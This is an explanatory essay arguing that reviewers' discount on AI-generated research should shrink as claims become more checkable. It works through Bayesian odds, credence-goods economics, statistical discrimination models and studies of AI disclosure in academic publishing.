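# Why the discount on AI-generated research should depend on how checkable the claim is

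## Source labels, checks and the gap between blind and labelled ratings

AI systems now write code, analyse data, prove theorems and draft whole papers, so reviewers increasingly have to judge their work. Reviewers who know that an AI system produced a piece of research often rate it lower than reviewers who read the same work and do not know. Whether the lower rating is justified depends largely on how much of the work reviewers can check for themselves.

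Suppose an AI system makes two claims. The first is that a rewritten program does its job twice as fast as the old one, and the reviewer has both versions on her laptop. The second is that a certain drug shortens hospital stays, based on patient records that nobody outside the project may see. Once the reviewer has timed both versions of the program on files she chose and compared their outputs, the label "produced by an AI" should hardly count, because the results don't depend on who wrote the code. For the hospital claim, she has little to go on except the text and what she knows about the source, so the source's past reliability matters a great deal, just as it would if the source were a human stranger.

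### What the gap between two ratings measures

A source label is information that tells a reviewer who or what produced a piece of research: an author's name, a university, a sentence saying that an AI agent ran the experiments. A reviewer gives a blind rating without that information and a labelled rating with it. The provenance discount is the difference between them:

provenance discount = blind rating − labelled rating

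A paper that scores 6 out of 10 blind and 5 with the label has a provenance discount of one point. If the label raises the score, the discount is negative. Readers can't forget a label once they have seen it, so experiments with human readers generally show the labelled and unlabelled versions to different people and compare the average scores.

The gap between blind and labelled ratings does not by itself show whether the discount is justified, because a rational discount, an inaccurate belief and blanket prejudice can all produce the same gap. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a claim is true at 70% when they read it blind and at 50% when they know an AI system made it. The relevant fact is the base rate, the share of claims from a given source that turn out to be true. If half of the system's claims of this kind have held up, and the reviewers could not test this one, their twenty-point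 reduction is a rational discount. If 70% have held up but the reviewers sincerely think that only half did, their belief is inaccurate, and better information would correct it. A reviewer who has seen the claim pass a demanding test she set and still takes off the full twenty points is showing blanket prejudice, a discount that she applies whatever she has been able to verify.

This ambiguity affects an argument in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a preliminary study by Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026). They had six AI models review different versions of 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. The versions of each paper differed only in the statement about how the authors had used AI. One of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored papers 0.48 points lower on a ten-point scale when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments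 than when it said that the authors had used no AI. The comparison is between two labels, so the figure is not strictly a provenance discount. Leysen and colleagues regard such a drop as a bias because the papers were otherwise identical, the reviewers had checked neither code nor data, and doubt should lead a reviewer to scrutinise the work rather than mark it down.

That is good advice wherever readers can check the claim. But two claims with identical text may not be equally likely to be true, because a reader cannot see from a table of results whether someone ran the experiment properly. If AI agents botch or invent experiments more often than people do, the source label is evidence about the table that rereading cannot supply. The rating experiment was not designed to find out whether they do.

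Blind ratings have their own problem, because readers guess who wrote the text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning experts abstracts written by people or by a language model. The experts could not reliably tell them apart, but their beliefs about the model's involvement strongly affected how much they trusted an abstract and how good they thought it was. They trusted abstracts more when the source was disclosed, even when the model had written the whole text. A blind rating is therefore still a rating under a label, which the reader has guessed. This result may not carry over to full reviews, because readers of abstracts mostly judge clarity and credibility.

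### Checkability

A check is any test that the reviewer applies to the claim itself, such as rerunning code, reading a proof or repeating an experiment. Checkability is how easily and reliably a given reviewer can find out whether a claim is true without trusting its source. Ease depends on the time, money, equipment and permissions the check requires. Reliability depends on the check's error rate, especially the false-pass rate, which is the probability that a false claim passes. Checks can also reject true claims, as when a reviewer installs the wrong version of a library and concludes that sound code is broken.

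Quicker checks are usually less reliable. Timing the two programs once takes a minute, but the difference might be due to a busy processor or might appear only with the sample file that came with the code. Fifty runs on varied files take an afternoon but let fewer false claims through.

Checkability also depends on the reviewer. A number theorist may read in an evening a proof that a chemist could not assess in a year, and almost nobody outside a laboratory with thousands of processors can test a claim about training a large model. Even when reviewers can check a claim, they may not do so. ICLR encourages authors to upload their source code, but its instructions let reviewers skip it. A reviewer who never opened the code knows no more about whether it works than if the authors had withheld it, though it is harder to excuse discounting a claim when an hour's work would have made the discount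 unnecessary.

The ranking below orders common kinds of claim roughly from most to least checkable for a specialist with ordinary resources. It is a judgement based on what each check requires, not on measured false-pass rates.

| Kind of claim | What a check takes | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Result of code that anyone can rerun | Minutes to hours on a computer | The test cases flatter the program |
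| Formalised proof | A computer run, plus a careful reading of the theorem's statement | The formal statement differs from the advertised theorem |
| Short argument or calculation | An hour or so of expert reading | The reader overlooks a gap |
| Long proof in ordinary prose | Weeks or months of specialist time | The error sits in a step that nobody examined closely |
| Experiment that is costly to repeat | A laboratory, funds and often years | The repeat is too small, or reproduces the original's flaw |
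| Finding from unreleased data | Access that the reviewer does not have | Invented or selected data can look like good data |

Individual claims can be much easier or harder to check than others of their kind. Code that needs a month on a supercomputer should be grouped with expensive experiments, even if its licence lets anyone run it.

An ordinary mathematical proof is prose for experts, and it leaves out steps that they are expected to fill in. A formalised proof states every definition and inference explicitly in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The reviewer does not need to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. She still has to read what the theorem says, because the computer cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in the paper, and one careless definition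 can make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivial to prove. She should also look for extra assumptions added as axioms. The parts she has to check take up a page or two, while the proof itself may run to thousands of lines.

### The several things a review judges

Reviewers assess more than truth. The review form that Leysen and colleagues adapted from ICLR's has separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, followed by an overall rating. It helps here to distinguish correctness (is the claim true?), completeness (did the authors leave out a failed run or an awkward case?), novelty (has someone done it before?), credit (who deserves recognition?) and importance (does it matter?).

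Correctness, completeness, novelty and importance can differ sharply in checkability within a single paper. If a paper presents a faster rewrite of a program, a reviewer can time it to settle whether it is faster on the files they tried. Timing is weaker evidence of completeness, since the authors may not have reported inputs on which the new version is slower. Checking novelty requires a literature search, which will often wrongly pass the program as new if an earlier version is in an obscure repository. Importance depends on whether anybody needs a faster program of that kind. Similarly, a formalised proof can put a theorem almost beyond doubt without showing whether it had already been published, for example in a Hungarian journal in 1962.

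A source label bears directly on who deserves credit, but it is at best indirect evidence on the other questions. A prize committee has to know who did the work, and it can't learn that by checking the theorem. A reviewer who sees an AI label may therefore lower her overall score because she thinks the authors earned less of the praise, even if she is just as sure that the result is true. Studies that report only an overall rating cannot separate this response from doubt about correctness.

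### Credence goods

Economists have studied a version of this problem in markets for repairs and medical care. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the vocabulary to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated goods that buyers can inspect before paying from goods whose quality they discover in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experimental study, gives clothes as an example of the first group and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair does not know whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment.

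Rerunnable code can be checked before anyone relies on it, as clothes can be inspected before they are bought. A laboratory technique is more like wine, since other groups will learn whether it works by adopting it. The hospital finding is a credence good, because a doctor can act on it for years without learning whether the analysis was honest or competent.

Car owners are advised to ask the mechanic for the part he replaced, which is a partial check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that having the old part proves he did not charge for a replacement he never made, but only a customer who can inspect it learns whether it was defective. Similarly, a genuine experiment log can show that the experiment took place without showing that it was the right one to run.

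Customers with relevant skill are also better placed to judge the advice they get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors may differ from other patients in their health and their attitude to surgery, so unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect such a gap if some patients can test the same advice more easily than others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also note that a customer who can make his own diagnosis may face no credence problem.

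Theorists disagree about how badly such markets work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices can induce experts to behave honestly under a few conditions, one of which is that the customer can verify the type of treatment or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who lack the expertise to assess the service before or after they buy it, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. Buyers of AI research are ignorant in the same way, but the comparison is limited because the sellers in those models profit by cheating, whereas an AI system's false claim may be a mistake.

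### When authors write the label themselves

All this assumes that the reviewer has a source label, and often there is none. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, He and Bu (2025) examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1%, declared using AI writing tools, although about 70% of the journals in the wider study had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. By then, for every paper that declared AI use, about 40 showed statistical signs of it.

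Those two figures together imply that roughly 17% of papers carried such signs. Because so few papers declared AI use, the share among those that didn't is still close to 17%. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing declaration. The estimate is rough because He and Bu inferred AI use from word frequencies across groups of papers, looked for declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements, and could not distinguish a paragraph polished by AI from one generated by it.

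He and Bu suggest that many authors don't disclose AI use because they are unsure what they must declare, and that others fear harsher scrutiny or damage to their reputation. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville whom Bradford interviewed for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, said of non-disclosure, "I would describe it as a lie." *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points to behavioural evidence that some authors hide the help they had, though they may just have learned to edit out a bad style.

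Disclosure is more common where a venue asks for it prominently. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* has since made a section on AI use mandatory. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these sections and found none in which the authors reported using no AI. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found that the share of engineering journal articles with a statement about AI writing help reached only 3.7% in 2025, and that four in five of those statements came from a single publisher. Whether a paper carries a label evidently depends on where it is published as well as on how its authors used AI.

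Most disclosure statements also concern uses with little bearing on whether a result is true. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the statements at ICLR 2026 mentioned editing the text and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that the 109 researchers in their survey most wanted authors to disclose. One statement appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) manually reviewed 150 disclosure statements and found that 71% reported help with preparing the manuscript and 21% reported other uses in the research workflow.

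A reviewer can still learn something from a self-declared label if she reads it narrowly. A plain admission that an AI agent ran the experiments is credible, since an author who expects a penalty has little reason to exaggerate the machine's share, and she can use it to decide which parts of the work to check first. A statement that AI was used for grammar gives her no reason to doubt the results. Vague wording is harder to use because, as Leysen and colleagues observe, authors who say AI "helped" run experiments may be describing any share of the work. A base rate drawn from papers that declare AI use covers only authors who chose to declare it or whose publisher made them, so it may be a poor guide to the much larger number who said nothing.

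## How a check replaces the source label: the Bayesian argument

A reviewer who knows the source label and roughly the base rate behind it still has to combine them with what she learns from the work itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described how the two kinds of evidence interact in his short essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and an equally surprising one from a teenage delinquent. Knowing only who the speakers are, Arthur gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. He then asks both for a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur understands the arguments, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage. But if Arthur hears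 a strong and a weak argument about physics from two people, and then learns that their credentials are the same, he still has reason to favor the strong argument.

The asymmetry comes from what causes what. Yudkowsky's causal diagram is a chain:

truth → argument → expert's belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim has to infer that good arguments exist, and from them that the claim is true. A listener who already has the arguments gains nothing from the first inference. In symbols:

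P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once Arthur knows the argument, the expert's opinion is irrelevant to the conclusion. This is called screening off. Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night puts the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they raise it to 90%, and the time of day no longer affects their estimate.

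Yudkowsky concedes that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority." A leading expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and hearing the argument cannot make up for that. Few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and judging the non-mathematical steps may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He accepts that a statement about probability theory deserves slightly more credence when it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than when it comes from him. But he thinks this advantage is easily outweighed, and notes that he once found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

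Commenters on the essay thought its conditions rarely hold. One said that people seldom give full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and often share only a fraction of the arguments that convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, said that popular cranks do well with listeners who overrate their own understanding, and that a partial evaluation can miss a single flaw that invalidates an argument. Yudkowsky himself offered global warming as a case where the advice fails, because a layman who tried to weigh all the observations would do even worse than one who tried to pick the right authority. These objections don't refute the chain, but they limit it to arguments the listener has tested, which takes more than finding a paper persuasive.

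### The odds calculation

We can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a check of a given quality should reduce the effect of a source label. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

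The prior odds describe the reviewer's belief in the claim before the check, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses the likelihood ratio to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. For a passed check, the ratio is the share of true claims that pass divided by the share of false claims that pass.

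Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 80% of the time when people make them and 40% of the time when an AI system does. These figures are hypothetical. A reviewer who knows the source but hasn't checked the claim should assign a probability of 0.80 to the human claim and 0.40 to the AI claim, a gap of 0.40.

Suppose she applies a weak check, such as reading the methods section for obvious mistakes. If 90% of true claims pass and 60% of false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds for the human claim rise from 4 to 6, a probability of 0.86. The odds for the AI claim rise from 2/3 to 1, a probability of 0.50. The gap in probability shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.36, so a reviewer who has only skimmed the paper has good reason to keep nearly all of her discount.

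A strong check nearly closes the gap between the two sources. If 95% of true claims pass and only 1% of false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 95. A claim that passes then has a 0.997 probability of being true if a person made it and 0.984 if an AI system did, a gap of 0.013. For a claim that fails, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.03, so a clear failure also narrows the gap.

The provenance discount is smaller than these gaps because a blind reviewer doesn't assume that a person did the work. If she thinks the two sources are equally common, she starts with a probability of 0.60. Her discount on learning that an AI system made the claim is then 0.20 with no check, 0.19 after the weak check and 0.009 after the strong one.

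The label has not lost any of its weight as evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The check raises the log-odds of both claims by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at log 6 (about 1.8 in natural logarithms) however strong the check is. The human claim always has six times the odds of the AI claim, but the difference in probability shrinks as both claims approach certainty.

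For most purposes only the probability matters, but someone who relies on many checked claims may still care about the odds. About 3 in 1,000 human claims that passed the strong check would be false, compared with about 16 in 1,000 AI claims that passed it.

### When the label drops out completely

Yudkowsky's equation is stronger than this result because it gives the expert's opinion no weight. In his chain, the expert's belief is informative only because it points to good arguments, and Arthur already has those. But a source label can also be evidence about errors that the reviewer's check could not detect. The check screens off the label completely only if the label carries no information about anything the check left untested.

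That assumption can hold even when the check leaves doubt about the claim. Suppose a result is true if and only if the code is correct and the data are sound. People and the AI system both have sound data 90% of the time, but people write correct code in 8 cases out of 9 and the AI system in only 4 out of 9. If the two kinds of error are independent, the priors are again 0.8 and 0.4. If the reviewer then checks the code with a method that catches every bug and finds none, both claims have a probability of 0.9. The remaining doubt is about the data, which are equally likely to be sound whichever source the claim came from.

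This works because the check is much more informative about the AI claim. Most of the AI system's false claims contain bugs, so only 7% of them pass, compared with 44% of the false human claims. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 13.5 for the AI claim and 2.25 for the human claim, and this difference exactly cancels the difference in priors.

A check can also make the source label matter more. Suppose that human and AI claims are equally likely to be true, with priors of 0.5, and that 95% of true claims from either source pass the reviewer's check. The reviewer looks for the slips that people make, such as totals that don't add up or a sample size that changes between pages. Only 10% of false human claims pass, but 40% of false AI claims do, because they are tidier. A claim that passes is then true with probability 0.90 if it came from a human and 0.70 if it came from the AI system.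 The label made no difference before the check, but it should now make a difference of 0.20, because passing is weaker evidence for an AI claim. If the AI system's errors were instead unusually easy to catch, with a false-pass rate of 2%, an AI claim that passed would be more likely to be true than a human one, with a probability of 0.98.

The reviewer therefore needs to know how often each source is right and how often its errors pass her check. Experience with human papers may have taught her only how often human errors pass. She can avoid this problem by testing the claim directly, such as by timing a program on her own files, rather than looking for familiar signs of carelessness.

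### Surprising claims

For surprising claims, which are unlikely to be right whoever makes them, passing a stronger check doesn't always mean a smaller gap, as it has so far. If the priors are 0.2 for a person and 0.04 for an AI system, the label carries the same weight as before, since odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 24 also differ by a factor of six.

| Likelihood ratio of the passed check | Ordinary claim: human, AI | Gap | Surprising claim: human, AI | Gap |
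|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.27, 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 95 | 0.997, 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.96, 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998, 0.9985 | 0.001 | 0.996, 0.977 | 0.02 |

The gap for the surprising claim starts at 0.16, grows to 0.42 at a ratio of 10, and falls to 0.02 at a ratio of 1,000. A check with a ratio of 95 almost closed the gap for the ordinary claim, but here it only brings the gap back to 0.16.

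Without a check, the reviewer doubts both claims so strongly that the label makes little difference. Moderate evidence raises the human claim's probability to the middle of the scale, where probabilities respond most to a change in the odds, and raises the AI claim's probability by less. Stronger evidence then narrows the gap by raising the AI claim's probability too. In general, as the evidence from a passed check gets stronger, the gap first widens if the two priors add up to less than 1. The gap is largest when the likelihood ratio equals 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two prior odds, which here is about 9.8.

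A partial check can therefore widen the rational gap between confidence in a human's claim and confidence in the same claim from an AI. Suppose a reviewer dismisses an astonishing result whether it comes from a human or an AI, then sees it pass a moderately good test and becomes much more confident in the human version. She may have updated perfectly, though she may look prejudiced because her discount grew after the check. Any test for prejudice has to account for how plausible the claims were to begin with.

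### Evidence that the source reports itself

A paper usually contains an account of its own checks: the authors say that they ran the code on fifty datasets, or that three analyses agreed. Such an account is weaker than a check by the reviewer, because she has to trust the source for it. Hahn and colleagues show how to include this in the calculation. The probability of reading a favourable report, if the claim is true, is

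P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

Replacing "true" with "false" in the same formula gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore combines the evidence from source and content by multiplication.

An imperfect source can raise a reader's confidence only up to a limit, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.6 and otherwise writes favourable or unfavourable reports at random, with equal probability. It reports a favourable result from an experiment that would settle the matter if it took place as described. The probability of this report is 0.8 if the claim is true (0.6 plus half of 0.4) and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who started at 0.5 can't rationally go beyond 0.8. Adding more datasets to the same report would not help,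 because she doubts whether any of them exist. She can get past the limit by running the experiment herself.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a source can matter. In testimony, the source's endorsement is itself the evidence, as when a patient accepts a treatment because a doctor recommends it. In transmission, the source passes on evidence from elsewhere, as when a laboratory sends a doctor a test result. Research papers usually involve both. A reviewer who can follow the reasoning from a table of results to the conclusion no longer needs the authors' endorsement of that step, but she still depends on them for the table. Collins and colleagues note that source information is not obviously relevant to a valid deduction, or to an argument whose facts the reader can all check. They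 add that most real arguments fall between these cases and complete dependence on the source.

They also found that people judge a source by what it says. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that speaker, and rated the speaker again. For example, a nurse recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a bad cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the drop. In another experiment, which never mentioned reliability, 416 people found a neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing when the speaker had earlier said something expected rather than unexpected, a modest effect of 0.38 standard deviations.

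This reasoning is sound up to a point. One of the two models that Collins and colleagues compare assumes that an unreliable source is equally likely to assert or deny a claim, whether or not it is true. Suppose a source has a 0.6 chance of being reliable and asserts something with a prior of 0.2. The chance that the source is reliable should fall to 0.375, because a random source is more likely than a reliable one to say something improbable. If the reviewer then checks the claim and finds that it is certainly true, the chance rises to 0.75. She should then also trust the source's next claim more, even if she can't check it, provided that reliability on one kind of claim carries over to the other.

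When an AI system makes a surprising claim that goes unchecked, the reviewer therefore doubts the claim and also trusts the system less next time. She should not count the same doubt twice by lowering the prior because the claim is odd and then treating the resulting distrust of the source as fresh evidence against the claim. Participants in two other experiments by Collins and colleagues went further and believed claims less after hearing an unreliable speaker make them. That is rational only if the speaker is more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true, and a source with a poor record may merely be uninformative.

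Agreement between sources can offset a claim's implausibility. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, analyse cases in which several independent witnesses who agree on an implausible report deserve more confidence than if they had agreed on a plausible one, because unreliable witnesses are unlikely to tell the same strange story by chance. Agreement between several runs of one AI model should count for much less, since the runs may share the same errors.

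Experiments suggest that people weigh source and content together, roughly as the theory requires. Hahn and colleagues gave 120 students one of three advertisements for an energy drink, said to come from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a significant difference for the middling advertisement, which relied on testimonials from athletes, but not for the strongest, which cited test results, or the weakest, which praised the drink's bubbles. This fits the idea that a label matters most when the evidence leaves room for doubt. However, only 20 students saw each combination of advertisement and source, too few to rule out smaller effects. Nobody could check the test results, either.

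Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, found a much larger role for the source. They asked 260 people how likely a fictional shopper was to follow someone's advice. From a neutral starting point of 0.5, reliable advisers raised their estimate by 0.26 and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.17, while strong arguments raised it by 0.11 and weak ones barely changed it. Madsen and Wong caution that they described the adviser's reliability in two statements and the argument in only one. Participants also had no way to test the advice, and the theory recommends relying heavily on the source in that situation.

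### Noisy signals

Reviewers often have to estimate how good a piece of work is, rather than whether a single claim is true. Economists studying labour markets worked out a formula for this. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider an employer who sees a worker's test score, which equals true skill plus random error. The employer's best estimate combines the score with the average skill of the worker's group:

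estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

γ = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance of the error)

The weight γ (gamma), which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how reliable the test is. The employer can ignore the group if the test is perfect (γ = 1), but gives every member of the group the same estimate if it is useless (γ = 0). Aigner and Cain wrote about black and white workers, and cited evidence that a standard admissions test predicted college grades less reliably for black students.

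For a reviewer, the score is the apparent quality of a paper. Suppose that human and AI papers are equally good on average, at 5 out of 10, but that appearances are a poorer guide to AI papers because fluent writing can hide bad work and clumsy automation can spoil the presentation of good work. Let γ, the weight on apparent quality, be 0.75 for human papers and 0.5 for AI papers. A paper that looks like a 9 should then be rated 8 if a person wrote it and 7 if an AI system did. For a paper that looks like a 1, the ratings should be 2 and 3. The reviewer therefore rates good-looking AI papers lower than human papers that look the same, and bad-looking ones higher. These differences cancel out in an average over papers of all qualities, so the average would show no discount.

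If the averages differ but the signal is equally reliable for both sources, the gap is the same at every level of apparent quality:

gap = (1 − γ) × difference between the group averages

If human papers average 5, AI papers average 4 and γ is 0.75 for both, an AI paper loses a quarter of a point relative to a human paper that looks equally good. A better check raises γ and shrinks this gap towards zero, as in the odds calculation. If AI papers also have a noisier signal, they lose most at the top of the scale. With the same averages and the earlier values of γ, an AI paper that looks like a 9 loses 1.5 points, while one that looks like a 3 loses nothing.

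Noise can also hurt a source when reviewers accept only the best papers. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which a test is perfect for one group and useless for another, and employers hire only workers whose estimated skill is above average. Employers then hire half of the first group and nobody from the second, although the two groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain thought this case fitted college admissions better than most jobs, and journals and conferences select papers in much the same way. In the example with equal averages, suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 3. A venue that accepts papers with an estimated quality of at least 7 would take about 9% of the human papers and 5% of the AI papers.

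An evaluator who dislikes risk has a further reason to mark down a noisy source. In another of Aigner and Cain's models, the employer marks workers down in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test, which is larger for the group with the less reliable scores. They doubted that this could explain the pay differences they saw, partly because a large firm can absorb a few bad hires. They also expected a large risk discount to create demand for tests better suited to the group. An editor who worries about publishing false results could ask for a better check on AI papers instead of marking them all down.

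All these results assume that the evaluator knows the true group averages. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption for employers by arguing that firms that persistently misjudge workers will lose out to firms that judge them correctly. Reviewers face little competition of this kind. A reviewer who underestimates AI systems may never find out, especially if she rejects their papers. Even an accurate estimate can soon become outdated as the systems improve.

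## What to check, and what a claimant's silence reveals

The calculations so far apply to a reviewer who has already made a check. In practice she doesn't have time to check every claim, so she has to choose which to test and which to accept or reject on a quick reading. The label can then affect her verdict both by setting her starting probability and by influencing whether she looks any further.

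### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that accepting a true claim is worth 10 points to the reviewer, accepting a false one costs her 10, and rejecting a claim is worth 0. A perfect check, which always tells true from false, costs c points. If p is her probability that the claim is true, her options have these expected values:

accept unchecked = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

reject unchecked = 0

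check, then accept only if true = 10p − c

The earlier priors were 0.8 for a human claim and 0.4 for an AI claim. Accepting the human claim unchecked gains 6 points on average and checking it gains 8 − c, so she should check it only if c is less than 2. Accepting the AI claim unchecked would lose 2 points on average, so without a check she should reject it. Checking it gains 4 − c, which is better than rejecting it if c is less than 4.

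| Cost of the check | Human claim | AI claim | Effect of the label on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Check | Check | None |
| Between 2 and 4 | Accept unchecked | Check | False human claims get through and false AI claims don't |
| Above 4 | Accept unchecked | Reject unread | The label alone decides |

Between 2 and 4, the reviewer accepts human claims unchecked and checks AI claims. She still accepts true AI claims, though the treatment looks unequal. The AI claims she accepts are more reliable than the human ones, since all of them are true and only 80% of the human claims are. Above 4, she accepts every human claim, including the one in five that is false, and rejects every AI claim, including the two in five that are true. This is still the best decision she can make when checking takes that much effort.

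A check is valuable only if it might change what the reviewer would otherwise do. In this example, its value is the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p), so it is greatest (5 points) when she considers the claim equally likely to be true or false.

Imperfect checks are worth less than perfect ones. The strong check from the earlier example, with a false-pass rate of 1%, is worth 1.58 points for the human claim and 3.74 for the AI claim. The weak check, with a false-pass rate of 60%, is worth nothing for either, even if it takes no effort. A pass raises confidence in the AI claim only to 0.5, and a failure lowers confidence in the human claim only to 0.5, where accepting a claim gains nothing on average. Skimming a methods section can therefore change a reviewer's confidence without improving her decision.

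### Claims that go unread

If the reviewer instead thinks that only 10% of the AI system's claims are true, checking one is worth only 1 point to her. If a check takes 1.5 points' worth of effort, she will check the human claim and reject the AI claim without checking it, so she now gives less scrutiny to the source she trusts less.

Higher standards have the same effect. If she loses 90 points instead of 10 for accepting a false claim, she needs a probability of at least 0.9 to accept a claim unchecked. The human claim, at 0.8, and the AI claim, at 0.4, both fall short. Checking is worth 8 points for the human claim and 4 for the AI claim, so if she loses 6 points for each check, she checks only the human's work.

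This behaviour can preserve a mistaken base rate indefinitely. Suppose the AI system has improved and 60% of its claims are now true, but the reviewer still believes the figure is 10%. Because each check uses up 1.5 points, she rejects every claim unread and never sees evidence that she is wrong, although checking would gain her 4.5 points per claim on average. If she had believed 40%, she would have checked the claims, seen about six in ten pass, and corrected her estimate. She is more likely to discover that she trusts the system too much, because she will use some of the false claims she accepts and find that they don't work.

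She can protect herself by checking a few claims at random. Twenty checks use up 30 points. If her low estimate is right, about two of the claims will be true, worth 20 points, so she loses 10. If the true figure is 60%, about twelve will pass, worth 120 points, and she will know to read the system's later work. The calculation for a single claim leaves out this benefit. An editor is better placed than a reviewer to do this, because few reviewers see twenty papers from the same system.

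### Evidence from landlords and employers

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Discrimination*, tested whether people neglect applicants in this way. In their model, reading about an applicant takes effort and is most useful when the average for the applicant's group is close to the standard for acceptance. The model predicts that a group with a bad reputation gets less attention in "cherry-picking" markets, where decision makers accept only a few applicants, and more in "lemon-dropping" markets, where most applicants succeed and decision makers are looking for the few to reject. The working-paper version (2014), which is the source of the figures below, lists the review process at leading journals as a cherry-picking market.

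Researchers emailed fictitious applications to Czech landlords, Czech employers and German employers, varying the applicant's name. The email linked to a personal website or résumé, so they could record who clicked. In the German experiment the link produced a server error, which let them see who cared enough to write back and ask for the résumé again.

| What the recipient did | Majority name | Minority name |
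|---|---|---|
| Czech landlord opened the website | 33% | 41% |
| Czech employer opened the résumé | 63% | 47% (Asian), 66% (Roma) |
| German employer clicked on the link | 81% | 75% (Turkish) |
| German employer asked for the résumé again | 31% | 19% (Turkish) |

Most of this fits the model. The landlords were not very selective. When they knew only a name, they invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to view the flat. They looked more closely at the minority applicants. The Czech employers invited only 9% of applicants to an interview, and they looked less closely at those with Asian names. The Roma result doesn't fit, since employers opened Roma applicants' résumés about as often as majority applicants' résumés but invited Roma applicants less often.

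In Germany, the gap was wider for the step that took more effort. Employers were also less likely to click on the link when the applicant mentioned an 18-month job search (73%, against 83% when the email didn't mention one). This suggests that any unfavourable signal can reduce attention, not only an ethnic name.

Information helped the minority applicants in the housing market. When the email contained a link to the website, the gap in invitations fell from 37 percentage points to 23. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant had a college degree and a steady job raised the invitation rate for minority applicants by 15 points, but left the rate for majority applicants at 78%, because landlords were already willing to see most of them.

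Landlords and employers differ in more than selectivity. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may look for different qualities in an applicant, or expect the information to be more useful in one market than in the other. Reviewers differ too, because an editor has asked them to read the paper. But they still choose whether to open the code or work through the appendix, and we expect an AI label to make them less likely to do either at a selective journal.

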